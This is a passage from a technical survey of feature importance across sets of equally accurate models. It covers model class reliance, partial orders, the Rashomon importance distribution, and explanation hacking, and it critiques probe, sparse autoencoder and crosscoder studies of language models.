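where n is the number of records, B is the most by which a model's loss can differ from the reference's on one record, and δ is the accepted chance of error. They then subtract a further term for the error in estimating reliance. With 10,000 records, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance grows by 0.029. If the loss is the error rate, that is nearly three percentage points of accuracy, which may be more than the original tolerance. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees give impractically wide intervals, and they use resampling to judge the uncertainty in their own analysis.

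That analysis concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers predicted its scores from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and computed how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. That assumption is weaker than assuming COMPAS has a particular formula, but researchers can't check it without access to the program.

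If software can list the best models, an analyst can also inspect them directly. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saved the 1,000 best sparse logistic regressions for a simulated dataset with 1,000 features. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 with a similar reliance score, and the paper interprets the two as nearly interchangeable. A fixed-length list isn't a full Rashomon set, though, because the next model after the cutoff may be almost as accurate.

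### Comparisons that hold in every accurate model

Ranges for single features don't always show which of two features matters more. If two features score 5 and 4 in one model and 3 and 2 in another, their ranges overlap, but the first scores higher in both models. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, therefore keep only the comparisons on which all accurate models agree. To check that one feature always scores higher than another, one can subtract the second score from the first and see whether the smallest difference across the Rashomon set is above zero. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs of features unordered and so gives up the completeness that Caraker and colleagues proved incompatible with matching every model.

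Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data with four features. The formula for the target treats x1 and x2 alike, gives x3 a smaller role at the input they examined, and leaves out x4. All five networks predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 for a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. The average SHAP score was higher for x2 (4.65) than for x1 (3.90), but the network with the second-lowest error ranked x1 above x2. The ranks of x1 and x2 still scored 0.87 out of 1 on a published measure of consensus. The partial order places both features above x3, and x3 above x4, but does not rank x1 and x2 against each other.

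The five networks are only a sample of the accurate ones, and a sixth could reverse another comparison. Laberge and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that averaged scores over trained models. Their own method covers the whole Rashomon set for linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. Its partial order leaves out any comparison that some accurate model would reverse. They also prove that the comparisons it keeps hold in the rankings obtained by averaging models or ranks.

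When features are collinear, a partial order can fail to rank any feature above another. Suppose we add an independent third feature, x3, that has a weight of 2 in every accurate thermometer model. Its shuffling effect is always 8, while the effects of x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 18, so none of the three features ranks above another in every accurate model. If we score the thermometers as a group, the group's effect is always 18, so it ranks above x3 in every accurate model.

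Laberge and colleagues suggest interpreting unordered features as "equivalently important". This seems unsafe. In our example, x3 is unordered with both x1 and x2, so it would be as important as each of them, yet Model A gives x1 a score of 18 and x2 a score of 0. When a pair is unordered, we know only that accurate models order the two features differently, or that at least one model gives them a tie.

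### The Rashomon importance distribution

A single unusual model can remove a comparison or pull MCR− down to 1. Which models count as accurate also depends on which records are in the dataset. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 records 500 times and computed the Rashomon set of decision trees each time. The set's size ranged from ten trees to over ten thousand. On one resample, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, where 0 means no importance, so some good trees didn't need the feature. On another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make it look indispensable.

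Their alternative describes how often accurate models give a feature a certain importance. They draw B resamples of the data with replacement, find the whole Rashomon set for each, and compute

RID(k) = average over resamples of (share of models in the set whose importance is at most k).

Each resample counts equally, whatever the size of its Rashomon set. Suppose one resample has 10 accurate models that all use a feature, and another has 10,000, half of which use it. The feature then has positive importance with probability (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Pooling all the models would give 0.50, because nearly all of them come from the second resample.

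For any one value of k, the estimate is within t of what infinitely many resamples would give, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

B ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 resamples. (The paper also says that 471 resamples give an error of at most 0.075 with 90 percent confidence. By the formula, 267 are enough, and 471 give 99 percent.)

This guarantee covers only the error from using finitely many resamples. A second theorem connects the distribution to the process that generated the data, but it assumes that models close to the true process in loss are also close to it in importance. The assumption fails for the thermometers because, if the true rule is 3·x1, then 3·x2 has the same loss on every dataset but gives x1 no importance.

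In four simulations with known rules, the method and four of the simpler methods separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly. In a harder test, the method's interval, computed from one dataset, contained the true rule's importance values on 500 new datasets 95 percent of the time. Each of the competing methods almost always missed the true value for at least one feature.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells. LINC00486, a gene nobody had previously linked to HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4 percent probability of positive importance. But its range of importance included 0 in 96.2 percent of the resamples, so a good decision tree could nearly always do without it. The result therefore doesn't support their claim of strong evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models", though it does support the weaker claim that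 most good trees use it. That is still a reasonable basis for choosing what to study in the laboratory. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells doesn't show how much the result would vary between people.

### Neural networks

The method of Donnelly and colleagues needs a complete Rashomon set, which in 2023 could be computed for sparse decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. Even with only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9·10²⁰ possible trees of depth 4, according to a count cited in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024). A neural network's weights vary continuously, so nobody can list the accurate networks one by one. A search like Fisher and colleagues' doesn't give a guarantee for neural networks either, because it has to find the true minimum of a loss at every step, and training a network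 may stop at a local minimum.

Researchers therefore sample accurate models, most simply by retraining with new seeds. Apicella and colleagues did this to study what they call decision-basis multiplicity, where models assign an input to the same class based on different features. Retraining is slow and finds only the networks that the training procedure tends to reach, as when the thermometer runs all ended near model B. A better approach is to search deliberately for the extremes. Fisher and colleagues suggest heuristics that raise or lower reliance on a feature while keeping the loss within the tolerance. With either method, the sampled range lies inside the true range, which may be much wider. Without a guarantee, researchers cannot tell whether it is.

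Li and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping one trained model f fixed and changing its inputs with an adjustable transformation m, so the new model's output is f(m(x)). They adjust m while keeping the loss within the tolerance. This works with any type of model and any loss. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Li, Deng and Barnard report that their sampler found a range of scores at least as wide as that of TreeFARMS, a program that lists all accurate sparse decision trees, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

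The comparison shows that the sampler is efficient, but not that it covers every accurate model. A program that lists every accurate tree finds the exact range for those trees, so a wider range must include other kinds of model or use a different criterion. The starting model can also limit the search. If m only rescales each feature, starting from model A gives logits of the form 3·m1·x1. None of these uses x2, so every accurate model in the sample depends on x1. The same rescaling can reach every model in the thermometer class if the sampler starts from model B. Running the sampler from several different trained models would reduce the risk of missing accurate models.

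*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, by Tohidian, Hill and colleagues from the same conference, computes model class reliance over linear models that are near-optimal in a neighbourhood around one input. This can reveal patterns that a global score averages away, but the resulting range applies only to those linear models and doesn't bound how much an accurate neural network might rely on a feature.

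### The choice of tolerance and model class

A range of reliance means little without the tolerance and model class used to compute it. The next table uses the thermometer data with noise variance 9 and nonnegative weights. It shows how much squared error rises after shuffling. Fisher and colleagues allow this difference as an alternative to the ratio.

| Accepted loss above the best | Sum of the weights | x1 shuffled | Both shuffled together |
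|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 to 18 | 18 |
| 1% | 2.7 to 3.3 | −0.05 to 19.8 | 16.2 to 19.8 |
| 25% | 1.5 to 4.5 | −1.1 to 27 | 9 to 27 |
| 100% | 0 to 6 | −4.5 to 36 | 0 to 36 |

The negative values come from models whose weights sum to more than 3. Their predictions are too extreme, and shuffling a feature with a small weight makes them slightly less extreme. In the last row, the tolerance is so wide that the set includes a model that always predicts 0, and even the pair no longer seems necessary.

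Researchers often choose the tolerance by looking at how many models it admits. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepted errors up to 15 percent above the best because this was "a stabilized midpoint" in a plot of set sizes. That admitted 16 models for California house prices, all forms of gradient boosting, and 27 for wine quality, from boosting and two types of tree ensemble. The plot can't show whether a 15 percent larger error would matter to users of the predictions. It is better to decide in advance how much accuracy one would give up for a model with other advantages, and to report how the range changes with the tolerance. A percentage also doesn't work when the best loss is 0, since it then admits only models with zero loss. Li and colleagues use a fixed amount in that case.

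Enlarging the model class can only lower MCR− or raise MCR+. Allowing negative thermometer weights, for example, removes the upper limit on the effect of x1, although the pair still scores 18 at zero tolerance. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds Rashomon sets from several types of model and many training settings at once. On one of its tasks, a neural network made perfect predictions, but a Rashomon set restricted to decision trees would have excluded it. An accurate network may therefore not need a feature that every accurate tree needs, and conclusions about "every accurate model" apply only to the model class studied.

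### Models chosen or built for their scores

When accurate models disagree about a feature, someone can choose a model because of the explanation it produces. Suppose x1 records a characteristic that a lender may not use, and x2 is a column that duplicates it. If the lender deploys 3·x2 instead of 3·x1, every decision stays the same, but the permutation score of x1 falls from 18 to 0. That score is correct because the new model never uses x1, but applicants are no better off. The score for the pair stays at 18, so an auditor who knows about the duplicate can still detect that the model relies on the prohibited information.

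Selecting a model for its explanation has the name x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured the opportunity for it in AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically and recommend the best. For each feature, they computed the share of accurate models that rank it in their top k, and defined

explanation hackability = 1 − the largest of these shares.

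If the feature most often ranked in the top k is there for 40 percent of the accurate models, the score is 0.6. Across 28 datasets, AutoGluon's median score was close to 0 at small tolerances, while H2O's scores were much higher and more varied. Scores for both increased with the tolerance.

Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models because of memory problems, but a smaller set would by itself tend to lower the score, since a few models agree more easily by chance. More seriously, they used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but a score based on weights for H2O's neural networks. Some of H2O's disagreement could therefore come from the difference in scoring methods.

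Manipulation is still possible when the score is 0, contrary to the paper's claim, because a score of 0 requires agreement on only one feature. If every accurate model ranks income first, but half rank postcode second and half rank age second, the score for k = 2 is 0. A lender could still choose whether postcode appears in the explanation. The score also cannot reach 1, although the paper suggests it can, because every model has some top features. With ten features and k = 3, at least one feature must be in the top three of at least 30 percent of the models, so the maximum is 0.7.

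A dishonest developer can also build a model to mislead a particular scoring method. Since 2019, researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit the artificial inputs created by methods such as LIME and marginal SHAP. The developer's model makes almost the same predictions as a discriminatory one on real records but behaves differently on the artificial inputs, so the scoring method attributes its predictions to a harmless feature.

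Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested whether measures of explanation quality could expose such models. They constructed explanations that named either the protected characteristic or a harmless feature as the most important, and checked which scored better on each measure. In ten comparisons on credit and crime data, two perturbation metrics, which alter the features that an explanation ranks as important or unimportant, failed three and seven times. This is unsurprising, since the metrics rely on the same sort of artificial input that the attack exploits.

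Their own measure, AXE, uses only real records. For each record, it finds the records most similar on the explanation's top features and uses the model's outputs for those to predict its output for the original record. The score is the share of correct predictions. AXE gave the true explanation the higher score in all ten comparisons, with 0.96 to 1.00 for the true explanations and 0.68 to 0.77 for the misleading ones.

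Those lower scores also show that the harmless features were poor substitutes for the protected one. AXE would have much more trouble with a close substitute. Either thermometer predicts model A's output perfectly, so AXE gives the highest score to an explanation that names x2, which A ignores. A lender could pass the test by naming a duplicate of the protected column. An auditor with access to the model can guard against this by replacing the protected column and its known duplicates together, using values from another real record. This also makes the altered inputs harder to distinguish from real ones, although a model built to detect them may still do so if the new values don't fit the rest of the record.

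## What changes when the features are learned inside the network?

The features scored so far have been inputs, such as columns in a table, pixels or words. Some concepts, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable, don't correspond to any single input. Researchers look for these in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. In a language model, they mostly study the list of activations that the model carries from layer to layer for each token.

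### Probes

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network. They can test whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones by recording its activations h for many examples of both and fitting a linear probe w·h to separate the two. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network's later layers use it.

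Suppose two internal units both copy the temperature, so that h1 = h2 in every record, and the later layers output 3·h1. A probe trained to predict this output could learn 3·h2 instead. The probe and the later layers are then like model A and its mirror image. h2 gets the whole relevance score for the probe, but setting h2 to 0 doesn't change the network's output. To find out which units the network uses, we have to change their activations and run the later layers.

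### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units make poor features because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting the activations as a sum:

h ≈ b + f1·d1 + … + fD·dD.

The decoder vectors di are the same for every input. Each number fi is at least 0 and measures how strongly feature i is active. The feature "fires" when fi is above 0. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ·Σ fi·‖di‖, where ‖di‖ is the length of di. The penalty keeps most of the fi at 0.

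For example, if the feature vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Apart from constants, the output of a linear probe is then approximately the sum of fi·(w·di) over all features i. Here w·di is the gradient of the probe's output with respect to feature i, so fi·(w·di) is gradient times input.

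### Features of a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that influence a probe with those that influence the network's answer. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to respond incorrectly, and measured its answer as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Their probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They took their dictionary of 16,384 features from an existing autoencoder, then ranked the features for the probe by the size of w·di and for the network by the average size of the answer's gradient with respect to fi.

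The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though this is far more than the 0.6 that random lists would share on average. The rank correlation over all features was also low, at 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted fi·di from the activations for sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer switched between True and False.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
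|---|---|---|
| Needed to reproduce the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues had to go past the top 100 to find 16 features on both lists, yet removing these features changed about twice as many answers as removing the top 16 of either list. This makes sense because both rankings are gradients and ignore how strongly a feature fires. Removing a feature that never fires has no effect, however steep its gradient. The first row takes activation into account, and its features that affect the probe most also affect the network most. Removing them changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction from the activations, which changed 18.1 percent. They therefore attribute the problem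 to the use of w·di alone, not to probes in general.

They also take the direction of the changes as a sign that the features high in both rankings are causal, since 86 of the 90 changed answers went from True to False. But 710 of the 800 answers were True to begin with, so about 80 of the 90 changes would have been from True to False if every answer had been equally likely to change. The comparison with random features is better evidence that the features are causal.

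Removing more features doesn't always change more answers. The share of changed answers rose to 31 percent after removing 96 features from both rankings, then fell to 10 percent after removing all 126, because the later ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

The probe is not unique either. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights, all with at least 98 percent training accuracy. The top 30 features under the strongest penalty and the top 30 under no penalty had about four features in common (a Jaccard index of 0.07). They avoided this problem by using a probe with no penalty setting, which makes the ranking repeatable, but other equally accurate probes would still rank the features differently.

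### SHAP scores and steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested relevance scores for autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and scored the features for each probe with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Then they steered GPT-2 by adding a set amount to one feature's activation and running the remaining layers. They measured the effect as the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

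The table gives the rank correlation between scores and steering effects over 116 features. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
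| Small network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the small network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more than with the steering effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that they have found the features GPT-2 uses. They are right, partly because the scores explain a probe while steering tests GPT-2, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail to match the steering effects.

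The failure on direction has a simpler cause. For the linear probe, each feature's global score is its weight times the difference between its average over 2,000 test reviews and its average over 100 reference reviews. Both samples are drawn at random from the same collection, so the averages differ only by sampling error. If a feature has weight 2 and averages 0.50 in the test reviews, its score is 0.04 when the reference reviews average 0.48 and −0.04 when they average 0.52. Because the score's sign depends on sampling error, it can't predict the direction of the feature's effect. The weights predict direction much better because this sampling error doesn't change their signs. The results therefore don't show that SHAP gets directions wrong for single reviews, where its scores for features that fired had a weak positive correlation with the direction of the effect of removing them (0.14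 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network).

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create cases with a partly known answer. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52 percent, about the same as guessing. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The comparison of "wonderful" with "awful" is also an imperfect measure of sentiment. It moved in the expected direction for only 70 to 77 percent of the edits, and this noise lowers every correlation in the study.

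### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

Autoencoders trained separately on two models produce two unrelated lists of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one list for both. It receives the activations of models A and B on the same text, computes a single activation fi for each feature, and reconstructs each model with its own decoder vectors:

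- activations of A ≈ Σ fi·diA
- activations of B ≈ Σ fi·diB.

The penalty for each feature is λ·fi·(‖diA‖ + ‖diB‖). If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, training should shrink its vector for B towards zero. The usual measure of this is the relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm of feature i = ‖diA‖ / (‖diA‖ + ‖diB‖).

A feature is labeled specific to A if its value is near 1, specific to B if it is near 0, and shared if it is near 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and these formed clusters clearly separate from the shared features.

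The cutoffs vary a lot between papers, and so does the formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, and Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, both use

½ · [(‖diA‖ − ‖diB‖) / max(‖diA‖, ‖diB‖) + 1].

For vectors of length 3 and 1, the first formula gives 0.75 and this one gives 0.83. The cutoffs are easier to compare by how long the second vector can be before a feature stops counting as specific to the first model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues use the strictest of the three cutoffs in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

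| | Cutoff for "specific to A" | Longest vector allowed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 0.95, first formula | 5% of the length in A |
| Minder and colleagues | 0.9, second formula | 20% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 0.7, second formula | 60% |

### Shared features that look specific

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to a chat model's activations and a vector of length 1 in the same direction to its base model's activations. With λ = 2, the crosscoder sets the length u of each reconstruction to minimise (u − 4)² + 2u for the chat model and (u − 1)² + 2u for the base model. The solutions are 3 and 0, so the feature looks specific to the chat model although the concept is present in both.

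The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because one shared feature incurs the same penalty as two model-specific ones. If a concept's vector has length 3 in both models, the penalty is 3λ + 3λ for either one feature with two vectors or two features with one vector each. The crosscoder may therefore learn two separate features for the same concept, one for each model.

Minder and colleagues check for both problems by calculating how much of a feature labelled chat-only is left in the base model's reconstruction error, relative to the chat model's. This ratio is 1/4 in the shrinkage example. They calculate a second ratio in the same way for the reconstruction itself, to see whether other features represent the concept instead. A feature counts as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B,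 most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only failed this test.

Their correction, BatchTopK, removes the penalty. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n·k features with the largest values of fi·(‖diA‖ + ‖diB‖) and sets the rest to 0. Small vectors no longer shrink to nothing, and recording a concept twice uses two of the n·k places instead of one. Most features that this version labelled chat-only passed the test.

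Minder and colleagues also checked the labels against the chat model's output. They added the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original penalty, the norms did not identify the features that closed more of the gap, and the half they ranked as less chat-specific did slightly better.

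This is strong evidence that the correction makes the norms more informative about the chat model. But the test covers large sets of features, so any single label may still be wrong. It also runs only the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't show that the base model's output is independent of these features.

### Specific features that look shared

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces reconstruction error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary has too few places for every concept, training fills them with shared features first.

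Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small language models they trained separately on the same text. One was an ordinary dense network and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their vectors in the two models were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity near 0).

They tried a correction proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which reserves some features as shared, forces each one's two vectors to be equal and gives these features a smaller penalty. The reserved features were meant to capture what the models have in common, leaving the other features to represent differences. Combined with BatchTopK, the correction gave 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. The reserved features had a similarity of about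 1 because their vectors are equal by design. The other features labelled shared still had low similarities, some near −1.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. That may be true, but low similarity isn't enough to show it. Suppose one network stores the temperature in its first unit and another stores it in its second, and both output 3 times the stored value. The vectors for temperature are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0, although the networks do the same thing. Nothing makes separately trained networks number their units in the same way. Similarity is more informative for a model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same weights. In that setting, Lindsey and colleagues found high similarity for nearly all shared features, and low or negative similarity for a few thousand. They suspect that the fine-tuned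 model uses these few thousand concepts in a new way, but did not investigate.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and fix the vectors of A's features at zero in B. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, their crosscoder found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more features as specific to one model. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

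For real models, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature's vector, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the resulting texts were. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the features reserved for one model more often produced an effect that didn't transfer. A transfer can also fail because the map translated the vector badly. The map did equally well on the shared features of both kinds of crosscoder, so a bad map is less likely to have favoured one kind, but the result for a single feature remains uncertain.

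### What equal norms leave open

A feature's decoder vector di describes what the feature adds to a model's activations, but not how later layers use them. In the table, a feature is active with fi = 2 in two small models. The effect is how far the logit falls when we subtract fi·di from each model's activations.

| Vectors in A and B | Logits of A and B | Relative norm | Cosine similarity | Effect in A and B |
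|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 3·h1 and 3·h2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 and 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3·h1 and 3·h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) | 3·h1 and 30·h1 | 0.91 | 1 | 6 and 6 |

In the first row, the vectors are identical, but only model A's output depends on the feature. In the last row, the cutoff used by Minder and colleagues would label the feature specific to A, although both models' outputs depend on it equally. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the angle between the vectors as well as their norms, but this would not help in either case.

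Equal norms also don't show that a feature means the same thing in both models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes crosscoders whose features are blocks of several numbers. On synthetic data, a single block often contained one concept found only in A and another found only in B, because A's vectors used some of the numbers and B's used the rest. Such a block can have large norms in both models even though they share no concept in it. This can't happen in an ordinary crosscoder, where both models' vectors multiply the same single number. But the crosscoder computes that number from both models' activations, so the feature may fire because of only one of them.

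Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* when they compared a language model before and after training it to imitate a stronger one. The vectors hardly differed between the two versions. To see when each version used a feature, they put that version's activations into the crosscoder's inputs for both versions and kept the stronger model's input fixed. In one experiment, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35 percent less often after training, a change that didn't show up in the norms.

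A feature can fire without affecting the output, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, replace the norms in the formula with effects. At several stages of a language model's training, they use integrated gradients to estimate how much setting a feature to 0 would reduce the model's preference for a grammatically correct word. They then divide the absolute effect at one stage by the sum of the absolute effects at all stages. This ratio is much closer to the definition of a shared feature, but it doesn't show the size or sign of the effects. With two stages, effects of 2 and 2, of 0.001 and 0.001, and of 2 and −2 all give 0.5. An analyst who claims that two models share a learned feature should report the effect in each model separately and compare it with a margin, as for input features.
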